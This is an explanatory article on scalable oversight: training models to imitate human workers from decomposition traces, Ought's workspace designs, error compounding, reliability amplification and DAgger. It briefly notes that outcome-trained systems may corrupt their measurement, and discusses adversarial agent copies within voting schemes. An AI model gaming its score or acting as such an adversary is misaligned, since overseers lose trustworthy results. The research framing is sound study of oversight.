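# Training models to imitate human workers from recorded decomposition traces

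## What a decomposition trace is and what a model can learn from it

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot do, or even check, unaided. For most practical tasks, a machine-learning model's training signal comes from examples of people doing the task or from people's judgments of the model's attempts. For some tasks, nobody can supply either. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the examples of designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large computer network.

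One family of proposals avoids this problem by splitting the work. Someone who cannot defend a whole network may still see that the job consists of handling attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways those two might interact. Almost any trained person can judge whether one line of a log file is suspicious. If many people each do a small piece and others put the pieces together, the group may be able to do a job that no member could do alone. This is slow and expensive with people, so the proposals would record what each person does and train a model to take their places. Ought, a research non-profit, drew up designs for this in 2017 and 2018, and OpenAI published an experiment in 2018 in which a computer program took the human's role.

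### One question, taken apart

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) illustrate decomposition with 384 × 19 in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Suppose nobody available can do that multiplication in one step, but everyone can add. The first person splits it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 and gives those to two other people. These are still too hard, so the person with 300 × 19 asks for 300 × 10 and 300 × 9, and the person with 84 × 19 asks for 80 × 19 and 4 × 19. The splitting continues until only single-digit products and multiplications by ten are left. The person with 300 × 19 then adds 3,000 + 2,700 and returns 5,700, the person with 84 × 19 adds 1,520 + 76 and returns 1,596, and the first person adds those two answers to get 7,296.

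The questions, subquestions and answers together form a question tree. Each question has its own workspace, a record of the question, any notes, the subquestions asked so far and the answers received. Each worker acts in one workspace and sees nothing of the rest of the tree, so the worker at the top doesn't know how anyone arrived at 5,700. If a mistake further down had changed it to 5,600, the top worker would have added the figures correctly but returned the wrong total, 7,196, unless they thought to ask another subquestion to check it.

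The trace is the stored sequence of what a worker saw and did. For the top workspace it comes to three steps:

| Step | What the workspace shows | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 × 19 = ? | Asks for 300 × 19 |
| 2 | 384 × 19 = ?; 300 × 19 = 5,700 | Asks for 84 × 19 |
| 3 | 384 × 19 = ?; 300 × 19 = 5,700; 84 × 19 = 1,596 | Answers 7,296 |

Isolating the workers makes it harder to get the sum done, but it makes the record more complete. A person who has spent a week on a problem acts on hunches and half-remembered dead ends that appear in no log, so a model trained on the log would be missing many of the reasons for each move. A worker who arrives fresh and sees only the workspace relies on little that the log leaves out, apart from what they already knew, such as how to add and what English words mean. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project page for this line of work, describes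 recording explicit actions in narrow contexts as the only concrete way Ought knows to turn thinking into data for machine learning.

### Two models from one record

A model can learn two quite different things from the multiplication.

It can learn the steps. Each row of the table is then a training example, with the middle column as input and the right-hand column as the output to predict. A model that learns this is a worker model. The method is behavioural cloning, meaning supervised learning that predicts a demonstrator's action from the situation in which they took it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the worker model the "human predictor" and write it H′. They store each trace as a sequence (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A): the question, then k subquestions with their subanswers, then the final answer. For the top workspace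 k is 2, and training adjusts H′ so as to raise

log H′(Q₁ | Q) + log H′(Q₂ | Q, Q₁, A₁) + log H′(A | Q, Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂).

The subanswers A₁ and A₂ appear only to the right of the conditioning bars, as information the worker has already seen. H′ therefore has to generate the subquestion that 5,700 answers and then use that number, but it doesn't have to produce the number itself.

A model can instead learn just the result. The top workspace then yields a single training example, the question 384 × 19 paired with the answer 7,296, which omits the intermediate steps. A model trained on such pairs is an answering model, which Christiano and colleagues call X. It answers in one call a question that took the tree many calls.

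People use "distillation" loosely for training either a worker model or an answering model. Evans and colleagues use it for training a model to answer directly what it could previously answer only through subquestions. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay on ways of supervising machine learning, also uses it for distilling a single subquestion module into a neural net, which is much closer to training a worker model. The distinction matters because the two need different data. A worker model must first be trained on workers' recorded decisions. An answering model needs question-answer pairs, usually far more of them, but they can be made without a person present.

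The 2018 training scheme exploits this. It runs four processes side by side:

1. The human expert, H, answers some questions with the current X supplying the subanswers, and the system stores the traces.
2. H′ trains on those traces.
3. H′ takes over the human's role and, again with X supplying subanswers, turns out question-answer pairs in bulk.
4. X trains on the pairs.

Only the first process requires human effort. Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need much less data than X because it learns only to pick subquestions and combine subanswers, not to solve whole tasks.

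Recording a single batch of traces may not be enough, because the worker's sensible next move changes as the subanswers improve during training. At the start, X answers at random, so the worker must decide what to do with nonsense. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues kept updating H′ throughout training. Traces in which competent people answered every subquestion contain few examples of a worker handling a bad subanswer, so a worker model trained only on those traces has little to imitate when it receives one.

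The two models also differ in how much computation they need to answer a question. A worker model used alone has to work through the whole tree. With two subquestions per question and twenty levels, the tree has 2²⁰, or about a million, questions at the bottom. An answering model needs only one call, but it doesn't produce a tree. Christiano and colleagues say that their trained answering model, X, will generally not mirror the decomposition that produced its training data, and may treat the problem as a whole in its own way. They consider this an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than looking at it whole.

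### The definition by levels of difficulty

Evans and colleagues combine the two kinds of learning in one procedure, iterated distillation and amplification. They divide a set of tasks T into levels T₀, T₁, …, T_N, each harder for people than the one before. The training data consist of solutions to the easiest tasks, T₀, and human demonstrations of splitting tasks in Tₙ into finitely many slightly easier tasks in Tₙ₋₁. The data need not include human solutions to any task above T₀.

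A model M first learns the T₀ answers by supervised learning. It also learns, again by supervised learning, to imitate the demonstrations: how to split a task and how to put the solutions of the parts together. Evans and colleagues compare these to the base case and the recursive step of a recursive algorithm. After that, two steps alternate for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

- Amplification: M solves tasks in Tₙ by splitting them into tasks in Tₙ₋₁, which it answers directly, and combining the results.
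- Distillation: M trains on those composed solutions until it can answer tasks in Tₙ directly.

For multiplication, T₀ holds facts such as 5 × 6 = 30 and 10 × 234 = 2,340, and a demonstration might split 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7. In the first amplification step, M works out 80 + 56 = 136. In the distillation step, it learns to answer 136 directly, so later rounds can use 8 × 17 as a step in larger problems. If all goes well, M can answer 384 × 19 in one call some rounds later. Each round adds only one level of splitting to what M can already answer directly, so the procedure avoids the million questions and nobody has to expand the full tree.

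Here M is both the worker model and the answering model. Splitting, combining and answering all turn one string of text into another, so a single network can learn all three, though Evans and colleagues note that separate models would also work. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives a more compact version. He writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M, and defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). With unlimited data, model size and training time, M would end up answering as an enormous tree of people consulting one another would. In a footnote he adds that M can replace the human part of the time, perhaps more often when it is confident, and that the procedure is then "effectively the same". This is true if M splits and combines questions as the human would have, which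 has to be demonstrated for any worker model.

Evans and colleagues never implemented the multiplication example, and they use it partly to show how the scheme can fail. A small neural network of the plainest kind cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call even from many correct answers, and this procedure trains it on its own earlier answers, which are worse. Larger networks also face a limit, because no model can in general compress an exponentially large tree into a single call. Evans and colleagues reply that an approximation may be enough. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a similar loop to compress an exponential search of possible moves into a network that plays very well, though not perfectly. Where the fast answer is unreliable, the system can also go back to splitting the question. The whole scheme rests on what they call a strong assumption, that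 people can split every task in Tₙ into tasks in Tₙ₋₁. School arithmetic guarantees this for multiplication, but nothing guarantees it for a question about transit policy.

### Why copy the steps

For 384 × 19, the natural way to train a model to give good answers is to train it on good answers, since a person with a pencil can produce the same pair as the tree with far less effort. Recording steps makes sense when no one can produce the answer. There are then no demonstrations of the full solution to copy, but people can still demonstrate a split or a combination, one workspace at a time.

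Ought also makes a safety argument for supervising process instead of outcomes. Training on outcomes adjusts a system to do whatever raises its score, but for forecasts over decades or for AI policy, the outcome data needed for a score are hard or impossible to get. Where a score exists, it is a proxy for what people want, so a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. Training on process supervises each piece of work. In Ought's question-answering example, one network turns questions into web searches, another picks relevant extracts from the results, and a third condenses long answers into short ones, each trained separately on human demonstrations or feedback. The hope is that a bad result could then come only from a chain of steps that a person would have endorsed one by one. This doesn't guarantee a good result, since steps that look fine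 individually can still add up to a mistake.

The case for learning from traces is strongest where the steps involve judgment. Christiano and colleagues sketch a comparison of two transit designs, with subquestions about usefulness, cost and risk. The worker who combines the answers must decide how much a cheaper line is worth if it serves some neighbourhoods badly. The right weighting exists only in how people combine the subanswers, so a model has to learn it from examples of them doing so.

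This carries over only partly to an answering model. Its training targets come from endorsed steps, but its computation within a single call is as opaque as that of any other neural network. Christiano and colleagues welcome the model's freedom to solve the problem differently from the tree, but that freedom removes much of the safety argument. Keeping the worker model and running the tree visibly preserves the argument but requires all of the tree's calls. Ought leans towards visible steps and limited amounts of opaque computation, but acknowledges that training the whole system end to end will almost always do better on any single measure of performance. Such training soon makes the parts lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones.

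### What the evidence has to settle

The most practical open question is how much data a worker model needs. In multiplication, the worker follows something close to a single rule, so the model shouldn't need many traces. The transit comparison has no such rule, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more data, and perhaps a good language model just to predict what the human would say. The traces may also be hard to collect. Evans and colleagues doubted that people's usual ways of solving problems would give the most useful splits, so researchers would have to work out how to split problems well and train people to do it before recording anything.

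A model that learns the workers' steps also takes on some of their limits. A faithful copy of a worker who forgets to check subanswers will also fail to check them, in every workspace of a very large tree. Some limits may come from decomposition itself. Hubinger points out that if hard problems require flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, a model that imitates the tree will lack them too.

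In mid-2019, Evans and colleagues could cite only one paper that implemented the full procedure, the 2018 paper that used a program in place of the human, and no published research on tasks in natural language. They were not working on the three projects they had proposed. Ought's project page lists talks, prototype software for splitting questions, a report on evaluating arguments about film reviews and, from 2022, a programming library and tutorial for chaining calls to language models. It does not list a worker model trained on human traces.

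## Ought's designs for recording workers and automating their steps

By February 2017, Ought had a plan for recording people's thinking step by step, but no recordings. The plan was for conversations that need real thought between messages, such as giving legal advice. Stuhlmüller (2017) called the approach Dialog Automation by Learning Cognitive Actions (DALCA) in *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*.

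### Predicting the next note instead of the next reply

Dialogue systems of the time learned to produce the next utterance from the transcript so far. Stuhlmüller thought this left the model too much to work out, because the transcript omits the steps between utterances. Before answering a client's question, for example, a lawyer may weigh several considerations, look up a definition and do a calculation.

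In DALCA, the thinking goes into a workspace, which Stuhlmüller pictured as an outline in ordinary language with notes on the dialogue, open considerations and things to raise later. Human helpers and the machine-learning system share the outline, and both can edit it. The system learns a function f from the current workspace to the next action. An action can add text, edit it, move an item or delete one. There is also a special action, WAIT. The system then runs a simple loop:

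```
begin with an empty workspace
repeat:
    action = f(workspace)
    if action is WAIT:
        do nothing until someone changes the workspace
    otherwise:
        carry out the action on the workspace
```

Adding the note "@alice What is your name?" sends Alice that message, and her reply appears under the question in the outline. She does not see most other actions. A human helper or a specialised program, such as one that works out the user's location from an IP address, can step in at any point by changing the outline. If the system needs help, it can post a question in the outline and wait.

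WAIT can mean waiting for Alice to answer or waiting for someone more capable to take over. The second use is an early form of abstention. It works only if f can detect when its own prediction is poor, a problem Stuhlmüller mostly set aside as separate from the design.

Training f would be supervised learning on pairs of a workspace and the action someone took in it. Stuhlmüller expected this to be somewhat easier than predicting the next sentence, though still very hard. He acknowledged the disadvantage that workspace actions, unlike dialogues, had not already been recorded. He suggested writing workspaces for only a few dialogues and learning from the rest without them. He also suggested starting with imitation and continuing with reinforcement learning, since purely supervised training can produce short-sighted actions. Both ideas still needed people to supply some actions.

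### A market for useful steps

Ought's *Dialog Markets* proposes a scheme in which a person with a question would chat through a mobile app and could pledge money towards a good answer. Human helpers would earn part of the money by improving the outline, and programmers could earn part of it by writing bots that did the same. Every human edit would also serve as a training example. A bot should leave the outline unchanged if it expects its action to earn a negative reward.

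Most edits would be tiny, and finding out whether one moved line was worth five cents could easily cost several dollars. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* starts from random audits. The payer evaluates each contribution in depth with probability ε, pays r/ε for an evaluated contribution worth r, and pays nothing for the rest. The expected payment is ε × r/ε = r, so contributors get the right amount on average, and the payer can make the expected cost of auditing as small as they like by lowering ε. But if an edit is worth 20 cents and ε is 1%, its author receives $20 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. The standard deviation is about $2, ten times the value of the edit, and few people would work on those terms.

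Ought refined this scheme by paying exactly what audited contributions were worth and predicting the value of the rest from signals such as the author's past rewards and other participants' votes. This makes pay steadier but gives participants a reason to game the signals. If long comments on a forum tend to be the best ones and length starts to earn money, people will write long, bad comments. This would be a serious problem for a training set, because a model that imitates paid actions would also imitate the padding.

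The market also did little to limit what contributors kept in their heads. Ought expected the same person to make several edits in a row, since understanding a new dialogue takes effort. By the fifth edit, that person may be acting on ideas they never wrote down.

### Workers without a memory

The design Ought presented in a May 2018 talk gives each question its own isolated workspace. The design has two components, the human policy and the transition function.

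The human policy is a map from contexts to actions. A context is a fixed snapshot of a workspace, and an action is one move, such as replying, writing a note or asking a subquestion. The policy is stateless, meaning that the action depends only on the snapshot. The transition function is an ordinary program that takes a context and an action and returns new contexts. If a worker looking at 384 × 19 asks for 300 × 19, the function returns two contexts: the old workspace with the subquestion added, and a fresh workspace containing only 300 × 19. Workers then act in those contexts, and repeating this process produces a tree of workspaces. Each workspace has a budget, which its worker divides among the subquestions, and this limits the size of the tree. Since the transition function is already a program, a worker model only has to learn the human policy.

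Short time limits are meant to make the human policy roughly stateless in practice. A worker gets about 15 minutes per workspace and should need at most a few minutes per action, which leaves little time to build up unrecorded ideas. Waiting for subanswers could undo this, because if the clock stops while other people work on 300 × 19, the person who asked gets extra hours to think. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a technical review from March 2018, discusses several remedies and favors giving the workspace to somebody else once the subanswer arrives. The three rows of the multiplication trace would then come from three people, each working only from the snapshot, without the previous person's unrecorded ideas.

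Workers still differ under these limits. The talk treated them all as identical for simplicity, though it called this "obviously false". To compute 384 × 19, one worker might begin by asking for 300 × 19, and the next would have to continue from there even if they would rather have computed 384 × 20 and subtracted 384. A model trained on both workers' traces could learn an inconsistent mixture of their methods.

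Isolated workers also need a way to handle material too long to fit in a question, such as a novel. Ought's solution was the pointer, a numbered reference to stored text or data that a worker can pass on without opening. If someone asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", the next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?" and can open #2 to find 5019, or pass #2 to another worker unread. With pointers, a worker can go through a novel a few sentences at a time. In one version of the system, workers opened a pointer by typing a command, as they did for every other action, so the sequence of commands showed what each worker had read.

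The talk's examples kept every question and answer to a sentence or two. Ought expected such narrow workspaces to make automation easier and, in the long run, to reduce one class of security vulnerabilities. A narrow workspace gives the model less to read before each prediction, but it also gives workers more chances to leave out something a colleague needs. Ought thought workspaces should probably be at least slightly wider than those in its examples.

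### Reusing stored actions

Ought proposed to automate the tree in stages. It would first reuse recorded actions, then have models imitate workers in situations nobody had recorded, and eventually replace a whole subtree with a single model call.

The system can reuse recorded actions without any learning, through what programmers call memoization. Before showing a context to a person, it checks whether anyone has already acted in exactly that context and, if so, repeats the action. Exact matches would be rare in free text, but pointers make them much more common. Ought's taxonomy uses the example of finding the length of a list. The worker sees only "What is the length of list #1?" and asks whether #1 is empty. If it is, the answer is 0. If it isn't, the worker asks for the remainder of the list, asks how long that is, and adds 1. Nobody needs to look at the items, so the actions from two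 workspaces, one for an empty list and one for a non-empty list, cover the structure of the method for every list.

Ought's *Patchwork*, an open-source command-line program from 2018, combined pointers with this kind of reuse and kept all its state in a data store. Users could inspect earlier trees of workspaces, but they could not always infer which actions had produced a tree, and could not recover which pointers a worker had opened. Such a tree would be an incomplete trace for training a worker model, because the opened pointers determine what the worker had read.

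Its successor, Affable, which Derek Elkins wrote for Ought in Haskell, gave the most striking demonstration of reuse. Ought reported around the end of 2018 that Elkins had used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. He asked the system what (λx.x)(λy.y) and (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z) evaluate to. The first expression applies a function that returns its input unchanged to another such function, so the result is λy.y. The second gives two inputs to a function that keeps the first and discards the second, so the result is λw.w. Elkins worked through both by following the small steps of the CEK machine, a standard procedure for evaluating such expressions. After that, the stored actions were enough to evaluate every later expression without a person's help, including exponentiation on numbers encoded as functions. They also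 reproduced infinite loops correctly. Elkins checked the stored actions by displaying them as code and reading them.

Two questions could be enough because the lambda calculus has only three kinds of expression: variables, functions, and one expression applied to another. The evaluator needs a rule for each kind and some bookkeeping, and working through the two examples apparently uses all the rules and bookkeeping.

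Open-ended questions have no such short list of cases. A worker comparing two transit plans has to open the pointers and read the plans, and the sensible next action depends on what they contain. Two different plans will almost never produce an identical context. Even a reworded question counts as new, though Ought suggested that machine learning could eventually recognise when two wordings mean the same thing. Elkins also knew the right algorithm before he started recording, so he could check the result against it. Nobody has such an algorithm for choosing a transit plan. Ought noted in its talk that workers with pointers can in principle carry out any algorithm, so if they fail at a problem, it will be because they couldn't come up with the algorithm in short pieces of work. Affable showed that recorded steps can run an algorithm somebody already has, which is easier than coming up with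 one.

The taxonomy describes one way to convert open text into a form that suits stored actions. The system starts a new tree with the question "What action should we take in context #1?" instead of showing a worker the text. Here #1 breaks down into words and the words into letters, all behind pointers. Operations on letters recur often, so the system could reuse many of them. However, choosing each action in the original tree now takes a whole tree of smaller actions, and someone has to work out how to understand a sentence through those smaller actions.

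### Imitation, abstention and the remaining 10%

When no stored action fits, a worker model can predict what a person would do. Ought did not expect any model to do this for general questions soon, so it wanted the model to abstain when unsure. If the model abstains unnecessarily, a person spends a few minutes on the step, but a wrong action goes into the tree, where later steps build on it, so even a low rate of errors could cascade. Knowing when to abstain requires a model whose confidence matches its accuracy, which Ought had already found hard to achieve in a separate project on predicting people's judgments.

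Calibration may be easier than prediction. Evans and colleagues wanted a calibrated model to decide when a fast answer needs backing up with a slower decomposition. They cite tests on convolutional neural networks, which were poorly calibrated by default, but rescaling their outputs with one learned number worked well. These results may not apply to a worker model, which has to write a subquestion rather than choose among fixed labels.

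Suppose that a worker model does become good enough to handle 90% of workspaces. In a tree with ten subquestions per question and six levels below the root, the number of workspaces is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111.

That leaves about 111,000 workspaces for people. At 15 minutes each, answering one question would take nearly 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. A tree with five levels below the root has 111,111 workspaces before any automation, so automating 90% of the work allows one extra level for the same amount of human work. Automating 99% allows two. In general, if each question has b subquestions and people keep a fraction p of the workspaces, automation allows log_b(1/p) extra levels. Ought was thinking of tasks such as considering every possible sub-phrase of a paragraph, where the number of actions grows exponentially,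 so automating a fixed percentage soon stops being enough. Even a worker model that never abstained would need enough computation for 1,111,111 workspaces.

### Replacing whole subtrees

If a model can answer each of the root's ten subquestions in one call, a person handles only one workspace and the model makes ten calls. The second half of Ought's talk explains how to produce this answering model by alternating amplification and distillation. Ought warned that training on the tree's questions and answers alone would be too simple. It expected to need adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make the model fail, and interpretability tools that let the people and models supervising the model examine its internal workings. It also thought that rich domains would require machine learning well beyond the state of the art in May 2018, and that efficient distillation would almost certainly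 not work for some of them.

In a later comment on the talk, Stuhlmüller said that he would now describe distillation in terms of reinforcement learning, since imitation is easier to explain but probably not competitive. He also said that the talk had mixed up training a model to take steps an expert would approve with training it to reproduce a tree's answers. He wrote that nobody could imitate the steps directly in the second case, because the tree would probably be exponentially large. A worker model is still possible, since it can learn from a sample of workspaces, as H′ did in the OpenAI experiment. But the last stage of automation, in which a model learns to reproduce the tree's answers, gives up the visible steps.

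One reader of Ought's talk objected that if the next model trains only on top-level questions and answers, a small group of experts thinking in the normal way could produce those pairs far more efficiently. This is true for questions that people can already answer, such as 384 × 19. The objection is no longer persuasive in later rounds, when the helpers in the tree are trained models and the tree may answer questions that the experts couldn't.

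The talk explicitly set aside the question of how much data this would take, noting only that the amount must not itself grow exponentially. In a comment, Stuhlmüller suggested two ways that might reduce the number of human decompositions needed. An expert who decomposes a question is in effect specifying a method, which a system could apply to very large existing datasets to generate more subquestions and answers. Training the model first on a different problem, such as predicting ordinary text, might reduce the need further. He did not estimate how many human decompositions would still be necessary.

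### Which steps are worth recording

Ought wanted to capture a way of reasoning that people would endorse, rather than thinking as it normally happens. Its stated objective for the model was to choose actions that people would endorse after deliberation. A trace, however, records what one person did in a few minutes. Plain behavioural cloning would copy that, including the moves that the person would take back after an hour's thought. To avoid this, someone has to prepare the workers before the recording or correct the traces afterwards.

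Some of the preparation would go against the workers' instincts. Ought's example is judging whether one sentence contradicts another. A native speaker sees the answer at once, so the trace has a single step and no reasoning. That intuition also doesn't help with a language none of the workers know. Ought wanted workers to rely little on their own grasp of the language and to build up the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. It acknowledged that finding the right decomposition is substantially harder than the task itself. Stuhlmüller later conceded "a bit of a sleight of hand" in the talk's examples. They split up particular problems, such as estimating a quantity, but going far beyond the workers' own abilities would require spelling out general procedures for learning concepts and reasoning with them.

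People are unlikely to break problems into small steps without training, and Evans and colleagues expected to have to train experts even for school mathematics. One of their examples asks for the derivative of f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ at x = 1, where g(y) = y − 2. A worker could write f as a polynomial, differentiate it, and substitute x = 1 to get 9. The worker could also split the first step into substituting for g(x) and expanding the result, and Evans and colleagues did not know how small the steps should be. They suggested starting with decompositions generated by an algorithm and adding human ones later.

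In July 2018, Ought still planned to put off extensive experiments with people until it had a web app that could reuse stored actions. By around the end of the year, it had started running small experiments with Mosaic, a web app that had no automation. Ought said the decompositions it would eventually want as training data were more fine-grained and more like algorithms than those its participants were producing. It was not actively working on any machine-learning projects of its own.

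## Theory of what an imitator inherits from the people it copies

Researchers had no worker model trained on human traces to examine, so they had to reason about what such a model would inherit. The term "human limits" is too broad here because copying affects some limits differently from others. A worker may lack the skill or knowledge for a step, or may know how to do it but run out of time or patience. They may handle the same workspace differently on different days. They may also consistently apply a mistaken belief or a value that other people would reject.

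| Limit | Does copying single steps preserve it? | Can combining many steps remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and knowledge | Mostly, since the traces contain only what workers managed to do | Only if someone can split the hard step into steps that workers can do |
| Time and patience | No, except that the copy learns any shortcuts that tired workers took | Yes, by giving more copies more workspaces |
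| Inconsistency | Yes, if the model varies its answers as the workers did | Often, by voting or checking, if mistakes are independent |
| Biases and values | Yes, especially those that most workers share | Not by voting; perhaps by having workers examine their own reasoning |

### Long hours and hard steps

Time is the easiest limit to remove. At 15 minutes per workspace, a tree of 1,111,111 workspaces would take one person about 140 years of full-time work. Copies of a worker model could fill many of those workspaces at once, without fatigue. Together they could answer questions that would take the original worker more than a lifetime, even if no copy were better than that worker at any single step.

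Ought noted that workers with pointers can run any algorithm once they have found it. Ought wanted them to use the tree itself to find algorithms. A worker would ask "What approach should we take to problem #1?", receive approach #2, and then ask for the result of applying #2 to #1. With a larger budget for the first question, the tree might find a method that no single worker would have thought of. Workers could also ask how best to look for approaches.

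The main objection to this is that some skills take months to build. Ought's example is a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. A normal reader has already solved many easier problems and picked up concepts and hunches that make the new one manageable. A worker with 15 minutes has none of that, so the workers in the tree would have to write down everything the reader had absorbed. Ought wasn't sure how to do this. One idea was to convert the relevant parts of the book into detailed statements of meaning that later workers could query. Ought also planned to test puzzles that people solve in the shower the morning after giving up, and fact-checking, where people seem to update an internal picture they find hard to put into words.

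Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the objection more sharply in an exchange with Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 OpenAI paper. He imagined workers who each last one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this example because no everyday metaphor explains the method well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. The workers could succeed by executing the code of a much smarter program by hand, but then they wouldn't understand what they were computing. That possibility makes Ought's point about algorithms less reassuring.

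Christiano answered that people should run the experiment. He wouldn't use the invention of Hessian-free optimization as the test, because developing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning at the time, but he expected success on tasks that looked even harder to him. He agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this limit a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each person had only a short time.

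Yudkowsky uses a Go program to show why the ceiling matters. Suppose a network's moves improve somewhat as it runs longer, up to a point. A second network trained to jump straight to the first one's state after 100 rounds, and then run on from there, only reaches the same point faster. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could keep improving because the rules of the game scored every finished game independently of the program's own judgment. A tree of workers has only the workers' own opinions of whether an answer is good. Whether that is enough depends on how far human thinking would get with unlimited time, and neither side of the debate had evidence that could settle it.

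### A 1% error rate over many steps

Even if people can split a problem perfectly, a large tree has many steps where a mistake can occur. Suppose a worker model makes the right move 99% of the time, and an answer is correct only if all 100 moves behind it are right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Engineers deal with unreliable components by doing each step three times and taking the majority result. A majority fails only when at least two of the three copies are wrong, which has probability

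3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to about 97%, but the computation triples. With nine independent copies voting in each workspace, even the tree of 1,111,111 workspaces would be entirely right about 99% of the time.

Copies of one model are not independent, though, because they learned from the same traces and have the same parameters. If each copy always gives its most probable answer, all three agree and voting corrects no errors. Random sampling adds some variety, but where the model has learned a wrong move, most samples will repeat it. Suppose half of the errors are of this kind, so that every copy fails together on 0.5% of steps. Three-way voting then gets all 100 steps right about 60% of the time, and adding voters cannot raise that above 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. The big tree would contain roughly 5,600 shared mistakes however many copies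 voted.

Some steps matter less than others. A rough estimate of a transit line's cost can still be good enough if a subanswer is slightly wrong, and a worker can ask for a check. But voting can increase the error rate. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time on a question, and the wrong copies all give the same answer, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

Voting also requires answers that can match. Three workers given 384 × 19 might start by asking for 300 × 19, 380 × 19 and 384 × 20 respectively, which are all sensible but all different. A simple majority vote works for the product of two numbers but often not for the choice of subquestion, which is much of what a worker model has to learn.

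### Christiano's reliability amplification

In October 2016, Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a way to vote when answers differ. He was more concerned with bad intentions than with arithmetic slips. In a related discussion, he imagined many copies of himself working together, one of which, on one day in a million, feels an urge to see the world destroyed. Amplification, which combines agents into a group, makes such failures more common. If an agent fails 1% of the time and one failure ruins the group's work, a group of ten fails about 10% of the time. If that group is distilled into a new agent and ten of those are combined, the failure rate is 63%. After a third round it is nearly 100%.

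Christiano describes an unreliable agent as one that is well-meaning with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. His procedure draws three agents at random, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. Each agent then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most approvals.

With ε at 1%, about 2.9% of groups contain exactly one adversary, and only about 0.03% contain two or more. If the system chose a proposal at random, a lone adversary would win a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. The scheme therefore depends on well-meaning agents recognising each other's proposals more often than chance. If a lone adversary wins only one time in ten, the failure rate drops to about 0.3%, and repeating the procedure can lower it further.

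Christiano listed several ways in which this is harder than checking a computer's arithmetic. If an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents with different good answers cannot agree, then nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the others and the failure rate stays at 1%. The agents also need similar abilities, since an adversary much smarter than the other two could lead them into a failure too subtle for them to notice. Debating proposals takes time that the agents would otherwise spend thinking.

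Voting on a sequence of actions causes another problem, because each of the three agents may have a different plan for the next ten moves. If one agent's first move wins the vote, the other two cannot continue its plan. Christiano thought the agents would have to work out a shared plan that any of them could follow. Ought's isolated workspaces should make this easier, because whoever acts next already has to rely on what is written down.

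Voting has to restore reliability faster than amplification uses it up. Suppose one round of amplification adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while one round of voting takes away Δ of capability and divides the failure rate by R. The combination makes progress if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten and voting divides it by a hundred, one round of voting offsets two rounds of amplification. The system still becomes more capable overall as long as voting reduces capability by less than those two rounds increase it. Christiano thought this condition was plausible but far from certain, and that the reliability of the human and of the training procedure would limit how low the failure rate could go.

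One reader objected that the scheme treats failure as random, with the same small probability on every question. A worker model that misreads one kind of question will misread it in every copy. Christiano treats such questions as a separate problem, security amplification, which the voting scheme isn't meant to solve.

### Drift after a first mistake

The error arithmetic also assumed that a model is as reliable after a mistake as before one. An imitator may not be, because its own mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstrator reached. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps. If a model errs with probability ε in the situations a demonstrator encounters, and a bad step adds at most 1 to its loss, then over T steps its loss can exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²ε. This is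 roughly because the model has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the model could average up to ten bad steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes were independent.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which this kind of growth actually happens. A simple version is a chain of yes-or-no outputs, each computed from the one before. A mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake flips them back. A model that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous output will get about 29 outputs wrong in a chain of 100 when it has to use its own.

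Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects demonstrations where the model actually ends up:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a model on the recordings.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to the second step.

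In DAgger's early rounds, the demonstrator can take some of the actions, so that a weak model doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach. At the end, the procedure keeps the model that did best on validation. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost then grows as uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best available model over the situations collected. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. It is small if the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, but it may be as large as T if a single wrong action can ruin everything that follows, and the guarantee is then no better than before. They tested DAgger on a racing game with a human demonstrator and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the demonstrator, and it beat earlier methods on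 both.
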